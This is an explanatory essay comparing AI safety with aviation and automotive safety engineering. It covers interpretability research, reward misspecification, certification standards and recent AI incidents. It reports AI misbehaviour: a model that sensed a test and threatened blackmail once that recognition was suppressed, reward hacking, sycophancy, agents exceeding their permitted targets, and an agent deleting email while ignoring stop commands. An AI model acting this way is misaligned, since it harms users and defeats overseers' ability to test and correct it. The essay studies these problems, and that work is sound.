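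*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a quicker method, the "Jacobian lens". For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens identifies the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Researchers can then list the words that the model is disposed to use at a given moment, even if it never writes them.

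Anthropic's summary of this work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space and report that nobody designed it. It emerged during training, like the circles in the small network.

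The lens has also revealed a problem with testing. In an artificial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing them may have disturbed other parts of the computation too, and Anthropic says only that the good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by recognising the test. Still, the researchers could not have discovered this from the model's behaviour alone. If the finding is correct, the test failed the third of the five conditions for repair, that tests resemble use, in the one respect that mattered.

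None of this work measures how much of a large model's behaviour people can explain. For the network that adds modulo 113, the five frequencies account for about 95% of the variation in the output scores. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes, from which they drew their published examples, captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, but this does not mean that researchers can explain a tenth of Claude's behaviour. The J-space also matters more than its size suggests, because without it the model still wrote fluently but almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps.

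Most of these findings about large models come from Anthropic's studies of its own products. Its researchers have access that outsiders lack, but they also have a reason to present the results favourably. Neel Nanda, who now leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings about the J-space on a model whose weights are public. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that their method would very probably miss important safety-relevant computations, so finding no problem should reassure people only slightly. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic does not know what determines which concepts enter the J-space.

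On this evidence, engineers don't yet understand the parts of large language models well enough to predict how the whole will behave, so the second condition for repair isn't met. They know the architecture completely, as the brake engineer does, but they only partly know what the parts do.

### Grown or built?

AI systems are often described as "grown more than they are built". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei credits this description to Chris Olah, a fellow co-founder of Anthropic who was among the first to study the insides of neural networks systematically. Amodei compares training with growing a plant. A gardener picks the species, waters it and puts up a trellis, which roughly determines where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training method, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge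 from these choices.

The small network supports Olah's description, because people set the conditions under which its trigonometric method appeared, but nobody specified the method. Doctors used aspirin without understanding how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how anaesthetics work, so Amodei goes too far when he adds that such ignorance about our own creations is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. It does seem new, though, to have this ignorance about a product that can write programs, give advice and operate a company's computers.

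Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longstanding critics of AI development, also claim that AI is grown in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare an engineer who can see a model's weights to a biologist who can read all of a person's DNA but can't tell from it how that person will behave. They argue that training will give powerful AI systems drives that nobody chose, and that such systems would kill everyone.

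Amodei accepts that AI is grown but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He wants researchers to develop something like a brain scan for AI, which could detect a tendency to deceive or seek power before a company releases a model. In 2025 he expected this to become reliable within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would arrive first. He said Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found about 3% of the model's concepts at most.

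The fact that AI is grown weakens the argument from making, but it does not show that AI is dangerous, since people also grow harmless things such as lettuce. To conclude that AI will lead to catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that training tends to produce unwanted drives and that nobody will find and remove them in time. Amodei disagrees with them mostly about the second claim.

### Is AI easy to control?

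The comparison with growing also leaves out much of what developers can do. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that a neural network is a "white box" because its developers can read and change every weight at any time. Developers also set every training signal, and training acts directly on the circuits that produce a behaviour. They can copy the model, run the same experiment on it a thousand times and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Parents and animal trainers can't do any of this, yet they often succeed. A breeder can choose which animals mate but can't open up a bee's brain and turn down its aggression. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) reports that the two put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, though he is much more pessimistic.

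Belrose and Pope are right that these powers are real and that comparing AI development to growing plants obscures them. Growers can prune the plant in Amodei's comparison, but they can't rewrite its cells. Nanda and colleagues could test their explanation so thoroughly only because they could delete any part of the network and measure the result. Developers can also replace a model with an earlier saved copy, which Warwick Kerr couldn't do with his bees after some escaped in 1957.

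Critics answer that having access to the weights does not mean understanding them. Someone with the full text of a book in a language she can't read can change any word, but she doesn't know which change will improve the story. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues more specifically that being able to read and write the weights and the internal activity does not let people control what an AI thinks about.

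Interpretability research has since weakened that objection. Changing "spider" to "ant" fairly literally controls what the model is reasoning about. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. Anthropic has also trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. Afterwards, the model behaved dishonestly less often in the company's tests, even though the training had not covered its behaviour in those tasks. Words such as "honest" also appeared in its J-space.

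Such edits can also be crude. Amodei describes "Golden Gate Claude", a version of a model in which researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. The researchers knew which feature they had changed and got the effect they wanted, but the edit did not give them fine control over what the model said. Such edits work best on concepts with a single obvious name, such as a country or an animal. Researchers do not know how to find a similar pattern for a rule like "Never mislead a customer".

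Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because the circuits that maintain it could do something more useful for the score. The network that adds modulo 113 offers some support. After the trigonometric method had formed, the memorised answers were no longer needed, and weight decay gradually removed them. But this took thousands of passes and depended on a setting the researchers had chosen. The memorised answers had also become useless for the score. If a hidden tendency *raises* the score, such as a habit of telling raters what they want to hear, training strengthens it.

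The critical reply also raises doubts about whether techniques that shape the behaviour of systems less capable than people will keep working on systems more capable than people. Experiments on today's models can't settle this, but they do show that developers have far more power to set and correct a model's behaviour than any breeder has over an animal's. Developers are much less able to foresee a model's behaviour, and they may not know to correct a fault they did not foresee.

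### When the objective is wrong

Setting every training signal does not help if the signal rewards the wrong thing. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gives a famous example. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a higher score. Players of the game earn points by hitting targets along the route rather than by making progress around the course. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, and they assumed that a high score would reflect this.

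The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting targets are a "shaping" reward, which an agent receives along the way to a goal, and that such rewards can change which strategy is best. With these points, going in circles was a better strategy than racing, so nothing had malfunctioned. Designers can avoid this by making the reward depend on position, so that the boat loses as many points moving away from the goal as it gains moving towards it. A boat that returns to where it started then gains nothing overall. But a designer has to notice the danger first, and the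 designers of CoastRunners were making a game for people, who already know that the point of a race is to finish it.

OpenAI's researchers had every power that Belrose and Pope describe. They could read every weight and could have chosen a different score. In Samuel's terms, the agent's "intention" to circle the lagoon derived from the objective its makers had given it, but they had not foreseen that the agent would do this.

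Belrose and Pope could reply that this fault was easy to repair. Anyone watching could see the boat burning, the damage stayed within a game, and the researchers could change the score and retrain the agent. All this is true, and it fits the argument from repair. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players or adding people's judgements to the score, and developers now use both ideas to train language models.

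However, people who rate a model's answers can penalize only the faults they notice. A rater who can't follow a long mathematical proof may prefer one with a subtle error to an admission that the model could not find a proof, and training then makes flawed proofs more likely.

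## Can the methods that made cars and airplanes safe be used on machine learning?

Airliner makers can't rely on noticing faults in use either, because the first sign of some faults would be a crash. They start from the accidents they want to prevent and work backwards to whatever could cause them.

### How regulators approve airliner software

A thrust reverser directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow an airplane after landing. In 1991, one deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent such accidents, engineers designing a reverser list the ways it could fail and rate how bad each would be, a process called hazard analysis. Failing to open on a long, dry runway is a nuisance, but opening in flight can be catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how to classify such failures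 and calculate their average probability per flight hour. The target for each catastrophic failure is no more than about one per billion flight hours.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, that number came from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each kill people, and dividing that allowance equally among them gives one in a billion hours for each.

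Engineers can reach such a figure for mechanical parts by multiplying probabilities. If two independent locks hold the reverser shut and each fails about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion. This assumes that nothing can break both locks at once and that mechanics promptly replace a broken one.

A mistake in a program is there from the first day, unlike a fault caused by wear, and it causes trouble whenever the program receives inputs that trigger it. Aircraft makers deal with this by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. The more serious the possible failure, the more evidence the makers must produce, and the more of it must come from people who did not write the code.

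Most of that evidence concerns requirements. One requirement might read: "The software shall open the reverser only if the pilot has selected it and at least one main wheel is on the ground." Engineers trace this requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and they have to remove or justify any line that doesn't serve one.

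At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough for the reverser, although its three conditions can combine in eight ways:

| Test | Pilot selects reverse | Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Reverser opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

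Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pilot's selection, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel. If a programmer had forgotten to include the right wheel, test 4 would fail.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, cites aircraft certification as proof that highly complex systems can have verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds, which AI regulation lacks. The airplane as a whole does have such thresholds, but DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, doesn't assign a failure rate to software. Engineers accept level A software in functions that must not fail more than once in a billion hours, although nobody has confirmed by measurement that it is that reliable.

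### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is

e^(−*rt*)

Testers who have seen no failures want to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*. They have to run the system until a system that bad would have had only a 5% chance of getting through, so they set e^(−*rt*) equal to 0.05. This gives

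*t* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the testing time *t* is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand airplanes flying day and night would need about 340 years. If one of them failed, the test would have to run longer, and if engineers then changed the software, they would, strictly speaking, have to start over.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded at NASA that statistical methods can't quantify the reliability of any life-critical software. They also rejected the shortcut of having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs would together make a very reliable system. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written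 separately by students at two universities. Over a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because inputs that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for others. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

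Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same formula to driverless cars in 2016. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

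Airliner makers have always relied on more than testing. They also know how the parts work, keep critical programs simple enough for people to review, and have decades of experience with similar airplanes. Tests alone never made a jet trustworthy to one part in a billion, though LeCun is correct that nobody would put passengers on an untested one.

### Two airliners that passed their tests

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of modifications aimed at possible causes, and resumed flights in March without knowing what had caused the crash. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 more.

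Investigators at Farnborough in England then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those it had made in service, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Repeated pressurisation had slowly cracked the metal, a process engineers call fatigue. Wreckage that the Royal Navy had raised from the seabed showed the same kind of failure.

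De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue, and its test section had survived more than 15,000 pressurisations. But engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to much higher pressures to check its strength. This stretched the metal slightly at the points of greatest stress and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the airplanes carrying passengers. Nobody realised that the test therefore didn't reflect real use. Once investigators understood the cause, de Havilland could redesign the cabin, and a new Comet was crossing the Atlantic with passengers by 1958.

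The Boeing 737 MAX is a more uncomfortable example because its makers had DO-178C and sixty more years of experience. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air jet repeatedly until the jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In December the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

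MCAS met its requirements, but they let it act on data from a single sensor, and Boeing's hazard analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Leveson, now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that most accidents involving software result from bad requirements rather than bad code. Engineers can't catch a mistaken requirement by tracing every requirement to a line of code.

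Both cases show that makers don't always find a vehicle's faults before people use it. In both, the makers had a chance to stop after one crash and did not fully take it. But both cases also support the argument from repair, because investigators could find out what was wrong. They could see the crack at the Comet's window and read in Boeing's design that MCAS used one sensor. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once per triggering event, and ensured that pilots could always overpower it. The FAA cleared the airplane to fly again in November 2020. Investigators of a trained network may have no comparable design description in which to find the fault.

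### Neural networks in the cockpit

Aircraft makers want to use machine learning, for instance to recognise a runway in poor visibility. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explains what goes wrong when they try to follow DO-178C. Tracing fails because nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. The rules about test coverage become useless too, because every input exercises every unit of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Full coverage of a network therefore rules out almost no mistakes, whereas the four tests for the thrust reverser ruled out particular ones.

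Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, since it responds consistently to similar inputs. A network that engineers freeze before installing it is consistent in this way, but it is difficult to show that it will also behave well on inputs unlike those in its training data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a method called learning assurance to replace the parts of the old method that don't work for machine learning. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained system performs as required on new data. Suppose a company wants a neural network to read the signs beside a taxiway. The company first specifies the conditions in which the network will operate, such as the range of light, rain and taxiing speeds. It then shows that its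 pictures cover those conditions, sets some aside for testing, and calculates how much worse the network might do on pictures it has never processed. It also checks that a little noise in a picture doesn't change the network's answer, and that the version on the airplane's small computer behaves like the version the engineers trained.

In this way the company can replace thousands of rules about what a letter looks like in the rain, which nobody could write, with a requirement that people can check, such as a minimum rate of reading the sign correctly under specified conditions. For such a task, the first condition for repair, a precise statement of the required behaviour, is mostly met. Tests can also resemble use, provided the airplane stays within the declared conditions. But engineers still don't understand the parts well enough to predict the whole, which is the second condition, so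 regulators have kept networks away from the most dangerous jobs. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA said it would at first accept no machine learning in items at level A or B, and would accept networks trained on unlabelled data only at level D.

The FAA has started with individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network meets the existing rules. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation and suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. Collins chose a level D function, where a failure would pose little risk to passengers, so that both sides could work out what evidence to require. The FAA's first approvals are for what it calls "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use.

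Both regulators worked on a common standard, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed why engineers could not reliably use the existing standards for AI. A draft of the new standard went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA also worries that the standard concentrates on how developers work rather than on how well the finished network performs.

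European rules are at a similar stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that these cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that a second proposal would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency published a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) warned that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

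According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), engineers have shown that some learned systems, including one that classifies runway signs, can meet conventional standards up to level C, but the usual methods are insufficient at higher levels. Formal proof, monitoring during flight and limits on a network's design each satisfy some of the regulators' objectives, but no single method satisfies them all.

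### Driverless cars

Cars already use machine learning for tasks where an error can kill people. The main international guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends older standards for car electronics to AI. Carmakers that follow it derive safety requirements for the learned parts, manage their data, and keep monitoring the cars after sale. It does not set a crash rate that a car must achieve. It is also provisional, because ISO has to review a PAS, or publicly available specification, within three years.

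The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company studied 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities. The margin of error is wide because such crashes are rare, and the company was studying its own product. But an analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, also found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

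Those 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. We can learn about injuries from them, because injuries are common enough to count sooner. By September 2025 Waymo had reached 127 million miles, but it had changed its software many times along the way, and the RAND calculation assumes that the system being tested stays the same. It can also be hard to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

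Supporters of the tool view can fairly cite Waymo as a success. Nobody can explain every weight in its networks, yet the cars seem safer than human drivers where they operate. The company achieved this by mapping each city in advance, limiting where the cars may go, supplementing the networks with ordinary software and extra sensors, and expanding slowly.

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Cruise's engineers could write a rule for that situation afterward, but they had evidently not thought of it before the crash.

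In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars repeatedly passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo updated its software and issued a recall in December. The district reported more cases afterwards, and in January 2026 federal accident investigators opened an inquiry. The requirement to stop for a school bus with flashing lights is very clear. The cars combine learned parts with written rules and remote human helpers, so the fault may not have been in a neural network. Still, the airlines that installed the new valve in the nose-wheel example did not have to wait to find out whether it worked.

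### Can anyone write the specification for an open-ended job?

A taxi has one job, and people already knew how to judge whether it was done well. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, the critic of Belrose and Pope, considers what would happen if engineers applied the same discipline to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. The essay draws on his work as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. He does not call himself an expert, but his colleagues there were building guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

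Their practices, as Byrnes describes them, were these:

- The engineers know exactly what the thing must do in every situation they care about, and which temperatures, loads and attackers it has to withstand.
- They have models that run from the tolerances of single components up to the performance of the whole, and these firmly predict that it will work.
- They design tests to produce masses of measurements and not just a pass, because a mismatch with the models may reveal something nobody had thought of.
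- They check every assembly as they build it, try the finished product at full scale where they can, and study near misses.

The solar sensor worked on its first real attempt, though no test could reproduce a trip through the sun's atmosphere. Its engineers' understanding made up for the lack of a realistic test, just as good trials can make up for not understanding how a drug works. Developers who send general-purpose AI into new situations have little understanding of how it works and little realistic testing to rely on.

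Byrnes thinks the first practice won't work for AGI. He imagines someone who owns an AGI and wants it to found a company and run it for decades, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business, because he and his employees had not yet invented it. Nobody could write one for the AGI either, and Byrnes thinks this is the point of having it, since an owner who could say in advance what it should do each day wouldn't need anything so clever.

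In 2021 Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. The next year he wrote there that people "just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". He pictured hundreds of pages that set out specific behaviours and acceptable levels of error for each area of use.

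Since then, AI companies have written documents of that kind. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and a commenter on Byrnes's essay observes that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT is writing down how the model should respond to requests about weapons, medicine or its own consciousness. Language models follow such documents fairly well, so Achiam was right that people could write something useful. But a specification also has to be precise enough to check. "Give balanced medical information" is precise enough only if two doctors would usually agree on whether an answer complied.

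One way around Byrnes's argument is to specify only what the AGI must not do, just as the makers of the thrust reverser don't describe every good flight. Another commenter recommends the methods Leveson developed for industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods identify the unwanted outcomes and the states of the system that could lead to them. Byrnes replies that a long list of prohibitions will not help, because an AGI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, while one that obeys the spirit would need only one line telling it not to do bad things.

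The way the boat in CoastRunners collected its points strongly supports the first half of that reply, but the second half goes too far. Well-meaning people often disagree about what is bad, and a new doctor who wants to do right still needs to know her hospital's rules on confidentiality. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, makes this case in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, arguing that countries and companies run on enormous collections of rules, with courts to settle the contradictions. He wants an AI to follow its specification exactly where it is clear, and elsewhere to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable, rather than work out for itself what is best for humanity.

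Barak also denies that people have to understand an AI's inner workings, since they already control corporations and large programs through contracts and technical requirements. But he concedes that nobody yet knows how to make an AI comply as reliably as high-stakes uses require, especially when attackers write some of the text it reads. This makes his view closer to Byrnes's than it first appears. A long specification tells a cooperative system what people want, but both think nobody has yet worked out how to make the system reliably cooperative.

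General-purpose AI meets the first condition only for some tasks. Developers can say precisely that a program must pass certain tests or that a model must not reveal a password, but they can't say precisely what it means to run a company well. Jobs that they can't define precisely are among those they most want to hand over to AI.

### Reliable parts and unreliable wholes

Perhaps engineers could start with a smaller goal, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time, as someone who replied to Byrnes suggested. This would not solve every problem of a world full of AI, just as good brakes don't solve traffic jams, but it could be a large part of the solution.

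Byrnes answers with the example of a car that its makers have tested only on a warm, dry, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car may be 99.99% reliable there but useless at high speed in cold rain. He calls a system reliable if it does a particular thing in a particular situation, and robust if it keeps doing it when the situation changes. He is willing to believe that language models can be very reliable, but notes that nobody had yet made one that users could not trick into breaking its rules. He thinks people would need to understand a system more deeply to be confident that it will work in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

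Each of them is right about different products. The taxiway sign reader works in fairly controlled conditions, because its makers specify the conditions for its use and the airline can keep to them. People who sell a general-purpose assistant invite their customers to use it in uncontrolled conditions.

Gradual progress might shrink the gap if each model is only a little more capable than the last. Byrnes doubts this, because at some point AI systems will have their first real opportunity to take power, and no safe test can include that opportunity. He compares it to a fear that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off bombs a tenth and then a fifth of the size would not make the full one safe to try. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, since smaller tests are informative if people know how the effect depends on size. Whether they are informative for AI depends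 on how well researchers understand what changes as models become more capable, and researchers still understand even one large model poorly.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has pointed to another difference from airplanes. An airplane has a huge number of parts, but engineers can understand and test them one at a time, so most of the work is making sure that failures are rare enough under realistic conditions. An AI product may be fairly simple software around one very complicated component, the model, and the failures people worry about most would come from inside the model. A company that deploys such a model is in much the same position as a bank guarding against dishonest employees. The bank can't inspect a cashier's mind, so it limits what she may do alone and checks the accounts.

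Other researchers have objected that this treats a gap in present knowledge as if it were a fact about AI. If interpretability improved enough, engineers might one day test the parts of a model as they test valves, but they can't yet separate those parts well enough to test them one at a time.

Some people hope to get reliability from redundancy instead. One commenter on Byrnes's essay, who has built dependable computer networks from undependable machines, suggests doing the same with a data centre full of AI systems, where most would check the few that go wrong. If two checkers each miss one bad action in a thousand and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together even though different people had written them, and copies of one model have the same weights, so a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive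 the others. Using models from different companies should help, although companies train on much of the same text, and somebody would have to measure how often the models fail together before multiplying their error rates.

Barak uses aviation to show how long it can take to make a technology safe. Modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and it took 50 years for deaths per passenger-kilometre to fall about a hundredfold. He doubts that AI developers have 50 years, since he thinks the field might go from the equivalent of bicycles to that of spaceships in ten. He also points out that aviation had a single outcome to improve, a safe landing, whereas AGI could go wrong in as many ways as there are uses for intelligence. Airlines know how many of their flights land safely each day, but a company whose model answers millions of questions a day may not know how many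 of the answers did harm.

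## Do today's AI systems behave like controlled tools?

AI companies sometimes notice quickly that a model is causing harm. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

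OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company responded to the problem. Staff studied feedback and usage for two days, and by Sunday they could tell that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they reduced the problem by changing the written instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The 737 MAX was grounded for twenty months, so supporters of the tool view can fairly say that some faults in AI are far easier to correct than faults in an airplane.

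OpenAI did much worse at foreseeing the problem. Its developers had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, the researchers' word for telling people what they want to hear, even though the company's written rules for the model discouraged it.

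OpenAI could correct the model without fully understanding the fault because it still had an earlier version that worked properly. This helped only because people noticed the flattery, which is fairly easy to spot when hundreds of millions of people are reading it. If the update had instead made the model's medical advice slightly worse, most users would not have noticed, and OpenAI might not have restored the earlier version.

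### Doing what people ask

Developers have since made their models better at following instructions and rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, and Astra never did.

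Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, better than Sonnet 4.6 did. Anthropic's more capable recent models did even better on its tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behavior matches what its developers want. These results are some evidence against the view that models become less obedient as they become more capable.

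These companies tested their own products, and other testers can get different results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web (2026) reports that in simulations Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The two tests used different tasks and safeguards, so both results can be correct. But a 0% score on one test doesn't mean that Astra always stays within its limits.

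A model that behaves well on average can still take bad actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still does reckless or destructive things to achieve a user's goal. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity and concluded that it represents these actions as transgressions while it carries them out. If so, the model's developers can't prevent such actions just by making sure it can recognize them as transgressions.

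Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on its user's own computer. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. The messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop had no effect, so she had to run to the computer to stop it.

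One incident isn't enough to estimate how often agents ignore instructions, but it shows how an instruction differs from a brake. A car's brakes work even if the engine has a fault, because the two are separate. When Yue typed "stop", she was relying on the same system that had already failed to follow her first instruction. The computer's own controls could stop the agent the way a brake stops a car, but she was in another room.

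### Repair by machine

When developers know which fault they want to fix, AI agents can now do much of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten faults to reduce, including deception, sycophancy, invented claims and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The agents worked mostly on small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

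Five agents worked on each fault at once. An agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then read the results of all five agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The scoring program used three to five public tests of the fault and calculated for each one

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

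The scoring program combined the shares by taking their geometric mean, which involves multiplying them together. If a method closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its score would be 0, whereas the ordinary average would be about 0.33. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing the fault in one kind of test and ignoring the rest. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

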